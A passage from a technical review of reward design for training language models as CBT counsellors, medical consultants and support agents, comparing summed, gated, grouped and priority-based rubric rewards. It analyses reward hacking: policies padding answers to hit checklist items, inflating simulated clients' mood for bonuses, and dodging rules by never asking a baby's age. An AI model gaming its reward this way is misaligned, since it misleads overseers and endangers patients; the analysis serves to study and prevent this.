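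The two skills left out of the reward also improved. With the new simulators, guided discovery rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7, and the use of CBT techniques rose from below 0.1 to about 0.6. These gains are encouraging, but the judge scores all the skills in one pass, so a good overall impression could raise every score. The human experts also agreed least on these two skills.

Huang and colleagues also had the judge score 133 real counselling sessions, which other researchers had already labelled as high or low quality. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13. The judge can evidently tell good counselling from bad, but this is weaker evidence that it recognizes good CBT, because the sessions came from AnnoMI, a collection of motivational interviewing rather than CBT. The trained model scores 0.61 on the same 11 skills, higher than the good human counsellors.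 This is probably more because the counsellors used a different method and the model was trained on this scale than because the model is a better therapist.

How much of the gain required RL? The paper compares four other versions of the same model on the nine rewarded skills, without stating how many sessions it scored:

| Version | Average skill score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.228 |
| SFT on human therapists' replies | 0.147 |
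| DPO | 0.342 |
| GEPA | 0.493 |
| GRPO | 0.593 |

DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of stored outputs, here the best and worst of four judged sessions with the same client. It used about as many judged sessions as GRPO, so its lower score is good evidence for training on new sessions from the policy as it improves. SFT made the model worse, possibly because human therapists' replies come from longer sessions, where few replies need to set an agenda or homework, while the model has only five replies to do everything.

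GEPA uses the judge's scores to improve the model's prompt without changing its weights. It achieved almost three-quarters of GRPO's gain, and did better than GRPO on homework. The original prompt told the model only to be a professional CBT therapist and to be "colloquial and concise", so missing instructions may explain much of the model's apparent lack of skill.

### Rewards for moving through the stages

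TherapyGym scores the finished session and leaves the timing of each step to the model. Other designs divide the session into stages. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) splits a first CBT session into 11 stages, from greeting the client and setting an agenda to asking for feedback. A separate controller compares the client's latest reply with a written goal for the stage. It moves to the next stage when the match is good enough or when the stage reaches its turn limit, which varies by stage from 2 to 10. The trained policy only picks one of seven intentions at each turn, such as "support" or "clarify", and GPT-4o-mini writes the reply.

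The reward for turn $t$ is

$$R_t = 0.5\,\text{Rel}_t + 0.5\,\text{SDC}_t - 0.001\,T_t$$

$\text{Rel}_t$ is an estimate, from 0 to 2, of whether the counsellor's reply follows from the client's words and serves the stage's goal. $\text{SDC}_t$ measures self-disclosure by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of topics like family and work. $T_t$ is the number of turns spent in the stage so far.

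This reward gives no direct credit for moving to the next stage. A turn with a relevance of 1 and a self-disclosure score of 0.4 receives 0.7, while the penalty for the tenth turn in a stage is only 0.01. Unless training discounts later rewards heavily, a policy would get more reward by staying in a stage until the controller moved it on. Yet the trained policy used fewer replies than a random one, perhaps because relevant replies also help the client say what the controller requires for the next stage.

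With simulated clients who had an anxiety disorder, averages over 100 sessions were:

| Counsellor | Stage-goal score | Counsellor replies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole procedure in one prompt | 0.48 | 50.0 |
| Controller, no intentions | 0.78 | 64.5 |
| Controller, random intentions | 0.77 | 50.9 |
| DeepSAGE | 0.85 | 46.1 |

The controller accounts for most of the improvement. Giving the model one stage at a time raised the score by 0.30 alone, while replacing random intentions with learned ones added 0.08. The controller also uses the stage-goal score to decide when to move on, and the reward compares the counsellor's replies with the same goals. A counsellor can improve its relevance by restating the goal, and a compliant simulated client may then repeat it. In the tests used to choose the settings, 39% of stage changes happened because time ran out.

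Zhang and colleagues had six experts review 18 DeepSAGE conversations. The experts agreed that two-thirds of the conversations resembled real counselling, and found recognizable counselling processes in half. In a separate safety test, when clients disclosed suicidal thoughts, abuse or a possible medical emergency, the policy consistently chose to identify "maladaptive cognitions" (unhelpful thoughts). None of the seven intentions it could choose from was to refer the client to emergency help, so rewards could not have taught it to do that.

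Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, reward progress directly. Their system also has one model choose a strategy, out of 15, and another write the reply. The client simulator keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100, which reflects how positive and engaged the client feels. After SFT on synthetic dialogues, the strategy model trains with PPO on these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
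|---|---|
| Client's emotion score rises or falls | In proportion, up to +1 or −1 |
| Session moves to the next stage | +0.5 |
| Session moves on while emotion is above 70 | +2.5 |
| Each step that departs from the current stage | −0.1 |

The large bonus should discourage a counsellor from rushing an unhappy client through a checklist, but it also strongly rewards cheering the client up. A counsellor that spends ten steps off topic to raise the emotion score above 70 and then advances nets 1.5, three times what it would have earned by advancing at once, even without the reward for the rise in emotion itself. Some steps, such as challenging a belief or asking about self-harm, are supposed to be uncomfortable, yet completing one properly with a distressed client earns only a fifth as much as with a cheerful one. Qin and colleagues use a separate emotion classifier to check for reward hacking,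 which may detect a false emotion score but can't determine whether the client ought to be cheerful at that point.

Four CBT practitioners rated 30 dialogues per system from 1 to 5. The RL-trained system scored 4.23 for its choice of strategies but only 3.51 for the client's progress, which the stage reward was meant to encourage. Qin and colleagues suspect that RL made the system apply strategies too rigidly. When GPT-5.4 wrote the replies for the same strategy model, the progress score rose to 4.05, so the smaller model's writing was probably part of the problem.

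*MIThinker*, by Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), trains a 3-billion-parameter model on real sessions of motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change. Training uses neither a simulated client nor a stage reward. The model reads a session up to some point and writes the counsellor's private thoughts about the client's state of mind and the best strategy. A larger model then turns these thoughts into a reply. Real counsellors don't record their thoughts, so the researchers had a language model reconstruct them from what the counsellor said next. After SFT on these reconstructions, GRPO rewards the right format, agreement with the reconstructed thoughts, and reasonableness as scored by a general reward model.

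Because each reward applies to one turn, credit is easy to assign, but the model can't learn to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. RL also added little in tests with simulated clients. With GPT-4o writing the replies, the share of responses consistent with the method rose from 93.1% after SFT to 94.7% after RL. The share of open questions fell from 82% to 72%, and the share of reflections that went beyond repeating the client's words fell from 74% to 63%. Yang and colleagues note that both figures moved closer to those of skilled human counsellors, who ask open questions about 52% of the time. They may be right, but the usual scoring treats higher as better, so the drops could be read as either an improvement or a decline.

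### A clinical score with heavy penalties

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) uses whole-conversation rewards to train Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated medical cases, with up to 60 turns each. The simulated patients hold back some information. In one case, a woman with swollen lips will say only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the model asks for its name. The pill is lisinopril, which is causing the swelling. At the end of the consultation, the model submits a diagnosis, an urgency rating, a management plan and a clinical note.

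Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the consultation with the correct diagnosis in front of it. Each of the six parts in the formula below ranges from 0 to 1:

$$R = 3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}\,\text{diagnosis} + \tfrac{3}{9}\,\text{management} + \tfrac{1}{9}\,(\text{history} + \text{communication} + \text{notes} + \text{style})\right) - \text{penalties}$$

The assistant's reward falls by 2 if it invents clinical information and by 3 if it recommends something dangerous for the particular patient. In cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, missing a danger sign also lowers the reward by 3. One step up the five-point diagnosis scale adds 0.17, the same as a skill point under TherapyGym's published formula. A missed danger sign therefore cancels 18 such steps, or an entire perfect score. The total penalty is capped at 3, so further mistakes don't lower the reward once the penalty reaches that limit. Cases that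 penalise missed danger signs made up only about 2% of the training mixture.

A further penalty starts at 30 turns and grows to 1.0 at 40, because without it the model tended to ask about as many symptoms as it could. Even with this penalty, the median consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns during training.

On 200 new cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the share with a missed danger sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%, and the share with a missed critical question fell from 65.5% to 43.5%. The rate of underestimating urgency went from 4.0% to 4.5%. The same system scored these results and supplied the training reward, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the cases, so Liévin and colleagues treat other tests as their main evidence.

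One of these followed 120 simulated patients over three visits each. Scores for management reasoning and patient communication both rose by more than 8 percentage points, but adherence to clinical guidelines rose only from 84.2% to 86.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the judge, but it used a different rubric and could consult the relevant guidelines. In a blinded comparison of 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained model's consultation 87.6% of the time. They preferred its information gathering 90.7% of the time and its management plan 75.3% of the time. The training clearly made consultations more thorough, but it seems to have done less to improve adherence to particular guidelines.

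### What simulated clients can't establish

Simulated clients tend to be too easy to help. Qin and colleagues observed that they often start out resistant but within a few turns adopt whatever view the counsellor suggests. Their simulator gives the client beliefs that particular topics can trigger, so the client argues or withdraws when the counsellor handles a topic badly. They tested 19 counselling systems with both kinds of client, and all 19 got better session ratings from the cooperative clients, by 0.3 to 3.3 points.

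The cooperative clients in that experiment follow a design called Patient-Ψ, which TherapyGym also adapts. TherapyGym's prompts specify hesitant and sometimes hostile clients, but a model can be hostile for a turn or two and then give in. Huang and colleagues checked the simulation by asking a person to match 40 conversations to their client profiles, and the person got all 40 right. This shows that the simulated clients stay in character, but not that they react to a clumsy remark as a person would.

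Making simulated clients more resistant doesn't ensure an accurate reward either. CBT experts agreed with 74% to 81% of the emotional changes in Qin and colleagues' simulator, depending on the underlying model, and those changes feed directly into the reward. Qin and colleagues also argue that large general models such as GPT-5.4 get high scores from language-model judges by avoiding conflict, and that human ratings contradict those scores. But the practitioners didn't rate GPT-5.4 on its own. Among the six systems they did rate, the one they liked best also got the judge's highest score for therapy skills.

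Most of these simulations also stop after one session. A therapist can earn full marks for setting homework that no client would do, because there is no later session to show whether it was done. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRMB* that reward models tested on short exchanges may miss faults that emerge only over a course of treatment. They built a benchmark from 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. The reward model sees a summary of the earlier sessions and has to prefer the original counsellor's reply to a subtly harmful one. Three licensed practitioners chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of a sample of 200 pairs, so the distinction is usually clear to experts. The benchmark still tests one reply at a time, and some of its cases are synthetic.

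Even a perfect judge of therapy skills would measure what the therapist does, not whether the client gets better. Improvement in a simulated client is weak evidence of benefit, because the client's distress exists only as text that a model produces to fit the conversation. In the DeepSAGE experiments, a general chatbot with no CBT instructions produced the largest drop in distress among simulated depressed clients, 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for DeepSAGE. Taken at face value, this result would count against the CBT procedure. Finding out whether a trained therapist model helps people requires a trial that measures their symptoms over time. Huang and colleagues cite a randomized trial of the chatbot Therabot that found improvements in depression and anxiety, but none of the models described here has been tested in such a trial.

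## Combining reward terms by sums, gates and priorities

The rewards described so far combine their terms in different ways. TherapyGym subtracts 0.1 for a missed crisis, while ResidencyRL subtracts 3 for some missed danger signs. Thoth gives zero reward if the format is wrong, and GUIDER gives credit for a path only if the answer is right. The aggregation rule determines which failures a policy can offset by scoring well on other terms. When researchers working on medical advice changed only this rule and kept every criterion the same, the trained model gave noticeably different answers.

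### The same criteria under four rules

The usual weighted sum is divided by the total of the positive weights, so that the best possible answer scores 1.

A multiplicative gate multiplies this sum by $g$, which is 1 if a chosen condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A soft gate has a floor above 0, so failing the condition reduces the reward without removing it.

Grouping divides the criteria into sets and gives credit for a set only if the answer meets everything in it:

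$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight. For a criterion that describes a mistake, $s_i$ is 1 when the answer avoids it.

Strict priority compares two answers on the most important term and uses the next term only if they tie, rather than producing a single number.

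Suppose a rubric for the case of the feverish baby has ten equally weighted criteria. Three form the triage phase: asking the baby's age, checking for danger signs, and giving the referral advice. The other seven cover fluids, blankets and similar matters, and each counts separately. The gate requires the referral advice, which is also the first priority.

| Answer | Sum | Grouping | Gate | Rank under strict priority |
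|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything except the referral | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 3 |
| B: full triage and five other items | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C: full triage and nothing else | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| D: only the question about age | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Under the sum, A scores highest even though it has no referral. Grouping puts B ahead of A, but A still scores more than twice as high as C, because seven pieces of general advice outweigh the whole triage phase. The gate puts C ahead of A, but it gives A and D the same score, so GRPO would get no training signal from a prompt where no rollout includes the referral. Strict priority still ranks A above D.

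A sum can reproduce this priority if the referral weighs more than the other nine criteria together, but only when comparing single replies. RL maximizes the average reward over many replies. If the referral has a weight of 10 and each other criterion has a weight of 1, omitting the referral in 1% more replies lowers the average by as much as meeting one other criterion in 10% more replies raises it. Training could therefore produce a policy that omits the referral more often but meets other criteria more often.

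The rules also differ in how much they reward progress on a single criterion. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$. Under the sum, raising $p_i$ always earns the same amount, here 0.1 per unit of probability. For grouping, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the marginal value as

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

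if the policy meets the criteria independently. Suppose it asks the age and checks for danger signs 90% of the time each. The referral is then worth $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.243$, more than twice its value under the sum. If the policy does each of the other two steps only 20% of the time, the referral is worth just 0.012. Grouping therefore encourages a policy to finish phases that are nearly complete and gives it little for isolated fragments. It also brings back the cold-start problem for any phase that the policy rarely completes.

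### Grouping the criteria of medical rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a summed reward with a grouped one called ProRubric. In the main medical experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on questions with about 20 to 30 criteria each. Doubao-mini judged answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the finished models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench criteria specific to each question, the same kind of checklist as the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

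No clinicians graded the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with existing physician labels for these criteria was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worse on complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57.

To build ProRubric's reward, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. It rewrote each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. During training, the judge returned one verdict per description. No program multiplied separate verdicts, so the requirement to meet everything in a group appeared only in the description's wording.

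One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

- emergency recognition, weight 59;
- possible causes, weight 118;
- expected examinations and tests, weight 36;
- clear communication, weight 20.

An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the first group but could still earn 75% of the reward from the other three. The weights are the totals of the original criteria, so possible causes count twice as much as recognizing an emergency.

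The results below are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
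| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |
| Original checklist, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

The summed reward raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the experiment, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. ProRubric did better than the summed reward on both measures, but its appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's.

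The comparison with word-for-word grouping is the best evidence that aggregation matters, because the criteria are identical. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost. ProRubric's rewriting and failure clauses added another 1.9 points, less than the variation between runs.

All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem to be necessary. ProRubric did about as well when the judge could give each group partial credit. A reward with no groups also worked about as well, with the judge reading the original checklist and giving the answer one score from 1 to 10. On the larger Qwen3-8B, training with this overall score gave an appropriateness of 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. In all the better versions, the judge considers several criteria together before giving credit. The overall score is the easiest to set up, since nobody has to regroup or rewrite the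 rubric.

SFT did better than any of these rewards. Each of its training examples was the best of six sampled answers by rubric score. The trained model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes against the rubric much less than 300 steps of RL do, and the examples may also have been better than anything the small model could write. However, SFT lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 12.0 points, while the sum and ProRubric each raised it by about 7.

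### Checking the incentive before training

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each reward changed, on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit | Sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
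| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the terms are summed, naming a single item raises the reward eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowers it. This encourages a policy to pad its answers and neglect the main point. Grouping removes the reward for naming items. Only ProRubric penalizes the needless test, probably because its failure clauses can forbid things that no criterion mentions.

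However, deleting the key advice lowers all three rewards very little. The marginal-value formula may explain why. If an answer already fails the triage group because it didn't ask the age, removing the referral doesn't lower the reward any further. Grouping gives a much stronger incentive to add the last missing piece of a phase than to keep one good piece in a phase that has already failed.

This test needs only the judge and some edited answers. For a procedure, a developer could delete a required step, swap two steps or add a forbidden one, and check that each edit lowers the reward by more than a paraphrase changes it.

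### Length, weights, KL penalties and judges

Answers trained on the sum were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so length might explain the loss of appropriateness. Halving the response limit made them 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones and scored almost ten points higher. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't show what would happen at that length.

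Better weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight of duplicates and formatting items, and penalized needless tests, and appropriateness was 25.3. In the ten-criterion example, tripling the referral's weight would reduce the reward for an answer missing only the referral from 0.9 to 0.75, so a model could still gain plenty of reward by adding general advice.

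A KL penalty had a larger effect:

| KL coefficient | Sum, coverage | Sum, appropriateness | ProRubric, coverage | ProRubric, appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

According to the paper, the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. This fits the results for the sum, where the largest coefficient leaves a coverage gain of just 1.8 points, but it fits ProRubric less well. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric kept nearly half of its coverage gain and ended only 6.1 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. For a medical assistant, that may be a better compromise than ProRubric without a penalty.

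Before running these experiments, the researchers set a minimum lead in appropriateness for ProRubric over the sum of 10 points at a coefficient of 0.005 and 5 points at 0.04. ProRubric led by 11.1 and 4.3 points, so it met the first minimum but not the second.

The choice of judge changes the size of the decline more than its direction. When Doubao-lite, from the training judge's family, did the scoring, the sum lowered appropriateness by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7, and the models trained with the sum, ProRubric and word-for-word grouping at 14.4, 20.3 and 22.4, respectively. Its scores therefore confirm that grouping helps, but not that ProRubric's rewriting does.

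When the judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. They disagreed about the model trained with ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it to the untrained model in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%, so it is uncertain whether training with ProRubric improved the medical answers overall.

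The rubric's content also matters. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness under the sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as word-for-word grouping had achieved. With the same addition, ProRubric scored 43.1 on appropriateness and 44.1 overall. The criterion isn't part of the paper's method because it resembles what the physicians' criteria check, but a developer who knows what experts care about has no reason to leave it out.

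### Differences between subjects

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, general dialogue and writing. They used 200 prompts per subject and four general criteria, such as whether the answer leaves out material that doesn't help. The changes from the untrained model were:

| Subject | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
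| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

An answer can satisfy many criteria in medical rubrics just by mentioning something. In the editing test, naming an item in a medical answer raised the reward about a third as much as adding relevant but unrequested material. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming an item did not raise the reward. Adding material still did, which probably explains why science answers also became less focused.

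Science was also the only subject where rewriting the criteria made a clear difference. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points there, while word-for-word grouping and the overall score each recovered at most 3.2. The science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the cause could be the shorter rubrics or the subject itself. Nobody has explained why writing improved under the sum.

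Grouping is less suitable when breadth is the aim. On ResearchQA, a benchmark where answers should cover the research literature thoroughly, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.1 with ProRubric and 62.9 with the sum. A sum might also work better for an exhaustive safety checklist, where each item has value even if others are missing.

### Credit that depends on an earlier criterion

Grouping treats every criterion in a phase as necessary for all the others. In many procedures, though, a conclusion is worth little without the finding that supports it, while the finding is useful on its own. A weighted sum gives full credit for the conclusion even when the finding is missing. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this error false credit propagation in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*.

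Their method, GEAR, discounts credit when a prerequisite fails. Before training, a language model reads each rubric and links criteria that depend on others. There are three kinds of link, illustrated here with examples from the instructions to that model:

| Link | First criterion | Dependent criterion | Credit kept if the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 60% |
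| Strong prerequisite | Explains that a potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 20% |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy | 0% |

The judge's scores are probabilities, so the discount is gradual. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, its adjusted score $a_i$ is

$$a_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl[\,1 - (1-\lambda_{ji})(1-a_j)\,\bigr]$$

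where $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit kept if criterion $j$ fails. The reward is the weighted sum of these adjusted scores. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to the conclusion about potassium but only 0.1 to the explanation that the level is normal. The conclusion's adjusted score is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.9)$, or 0.25. With every $\lambda$ set to 1 the formula becomes an ordinary sum, and with every $\lambda$ set to 0 and yes-or-no verdicts it becomes a set of hard gates.

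Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only the aggregation. Qwen3-8B was the training judge, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored the results. The averages over the three tasks were:

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
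| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy judging, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. If a judge wrongly rejects a satisfied criterion 10% of the time, an answer that meets three linked criteria passes all of them only 73% of the time. This problem may affect ProRubric less because the judge gives one verdict for the whole group.

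Writing a dependency into the criterion, such as "only if the answer explains that the level is normal", and then summing as usual raised the average by 3.5 to 3.8 points, more than half of GEAR's advantage over the sum. Random links between criteria lowered the score slightly, so the benefit doesn't come just from giving less credit. The ranking also held under graders from other model families. On HealthBench, using the official setup with GPT-4.1, the sum scored 55.2, hard gates 53.6 and GEAR 61.5.

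These scores measure how many rubric criteria an answer satisfies, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls coverage. GEAR has no comparable test on other kinds of criteria, so it might raise coverage and still produce long answers that make the referral hard to find. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, human raters preferred GEAR's answer to the sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. The raters judged how well answers seemed to follow the rubric and did not check them for medical or legal accuracy.

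The link in the pregnancy example also poses a risk for procedures, because it activates the penalty for recommending an unsafe drug only if the answer mentions the pregnancy. Under the published formula, an answer that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy would escape the penalty. LSRIF's conditional reward has a similar weakness.

### Weighted checks and a rulebook gate in customer support

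*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) studied a deployed customer-support agent, a Qwen3.6-27B model trained to answer questions about a referral programme that pays customers for inviting friends. Replacing an overall score for following the rulebook with separate weighted checks lowered the agent's hallucination rate from 12.3% to 8.1%. This seems at first to contradict the results in favour of grouping.

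The training data consisted of past conversations with human operators, whose replies were unreliable examples for the agent to imitate. A verification program based on GPT-5.2 checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 replies against the knowledge base and customer records available to the agent. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had nothing unresolved. The operators had rarely been wrong, but about half of the unsupported claims depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete in the agent's data, so an agent that imitated the replies would learn to state things it couldn't know. In a test on 100 examples, about a third of the gaps the program flagged were not real.

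Stoianov and colleagues tried rewriting the replies to remove unsupported claims and using the result for SFT. The agent then addressed the customer's request in only 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% after SFT on filtered examples from GPT-5.5. For RL they therefore used only the verified claims, as a list of facts that a good answer should cover. Their main reward was

$$R = \min\left(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c) + r_{\text{ret}}\right) \times w_{\text{rule}}$$

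Here $p$ is precision, which scores how well the retrieved evidence supports the agent's claims. The term $c$ is coverage of the verified operator claims, adjusted for whether the answer meets the customer's need. The small bonus $r_{\text{ret}}$, which also depends on precision, encourages the agent to look things up. A later version also penalized very long or malformed outputs.

With the rulebook gate, $w_{\text{rule}}$ was $0.4 + 0.6g$, where $g$ was a judge's overall score for following the rules. With the weighted checks, it was $0.4 + 0.6(1-v)$, where $v$ was the total weight of the violations in the answer, capped at 1. Both versions multiply the reward by $w_{\text{rule}}$, which leaves at least 40% of it. The comparison is therefore between two ways of computing a soft gate, and doesn't show that sums work better than gates.

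| Reward | Hallucination rate | Request addressed | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of $p$ and $c$, no rule term | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Harmonic mean, rulebook gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Precision-based reward, rulebook gate | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Precision-based reward, weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |

The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that a judge flagged for making unsupported claims, contradicting the evidence or breaking rules. Adding the gate lowered this rate a lot, and the weighted checks then lowered it further.

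One reason is that the checks targeted mistakes the policy was making. Professional assessors reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned their comments into 14 possible checks. They kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the gate-trained agent's answers and flagged them significantly more often than operators' replies. The new version also added a penalty for failing to address the customer's request, which probably explains much of the ten-point rise in that column. Because the experiment introduced the weights and the new criteria together, their effects can't be separated.

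The support checks also give a policy less opportunity to raise its score by adding text. In the medical rubrics, most criteria reward something that the answer includes, so a longer answer can score higher. The support checks penalize violations, and extra text can't offset the penalty for disclosing another customer's bonus. Any unsupported claim in that text also lowers $p$, which multiplies the main part of the reward. Itemized scoring is probably much safer for prohibitions than for desirable content.

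GPT-5.5 supplied both the training rewards and the offline scores, so the improvement from 12.3% to 8.1% may be partly specific to that judge. The final agent did well in tests with real customers, but those tests did not include the version with the rulebook gate. In a randomized test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older bot, and the rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours was 28.9%, compared with 34.1%. Assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of the segments they reviewed.

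### Tracking violations separately from reward

Subtracting a penalty for violations, or multiplying the reward to reduce it, still mixes violations with everything else the reward measures. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that must obey rules, Alcaraz (2026) argues for keeping violations separate. If the task reward has no upper limit, a large enough gain can always outweigh a fixed penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation raises a negative reward, such as −5, to 0 and makes two violations no worse than one. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can penalize repeated violations, but it still makes a negative reward less negative.

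The alternative is to learn two estimates for each action $a$ in a situation $s$. $Q_R(s,a)$ predicts the total reward that will follow, and $Q_V(s,a)$ predicts the violations, counting each as −1. The agent first keeps only the actions with acceptable violations, then picks the one with the highest reward:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a:\; Q_V(s,a)\, \ge\, C} Q_R(s,a)$$

If the threshold $C$ is −0.1, the agent rejects an action with 0.6 expected violations no matter how much reward it would bring. When no action meets the threshold, the agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations. This is a form of strict priority, in which the agent may not trade compliance for better performance.

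The thesis applies this method to a simulated taxi, and it doesn't transfer directly to a language model because GRPO doesn't train estimates of future reward or violations. The nearest equivalent might be ranking the rollouts for a prompt first by their violations and then by their other scores. Some of the objections are also weaker here, since rubric rewards usually have a maximum. The problem of counting remains, because the most serious checks in the customer-support reward have a weight of 0.5, so failing two of them reduces the multiplier to its floor and a third violation doesn't lower it further.

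A developer who trains on a single number can still record violations separately. A combined score could easily have hidden the crises that TherapyGym's model missed when it was trained without a safety penalty.

The accuracy of a separate violation count depends on its test for when a rule applies. Alcaraz describes norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around a rule by exploiting situations where it doesn't apply. An assistant could do something similar by never asking the baby's age. If the violation counter uses only the conversation, it has no evidence that the baby is under two months old, so it would record no violation when the assistant suggests paracetamol.

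## How the optimizer handles several reward terms

An aggregation rule determines each rollout's reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which can change how much each reward term affects the update. As a result, a heavily weighted term may have no effect on an update that is determined by a term with a tiny weight.

### Written weights and actual influence

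Take a reward that is a weighted sum. Let $w_k$ be the weight of term $k$, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of that term within the group, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total reward. Let $z_{ik}$ be rollout $i$'s score on term $k$ after normalizing that term alone. GRPO's advantage is then

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma}\, z_{ik}$$

A term's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how much the rollouts differ on it. If every rollout includes the referral, the referral term has no effect, whatever its weight, which is harmless. But if the rollouts differ on only one term, $\sigma$ equals $w_k\sigma_k$ and the weight cancels. If no rollout includes the referral and the rollouts differ only in formatting, a bonus for tidy formatting determines the whole update, with the same effect whether its weight is 1 or 0.01.

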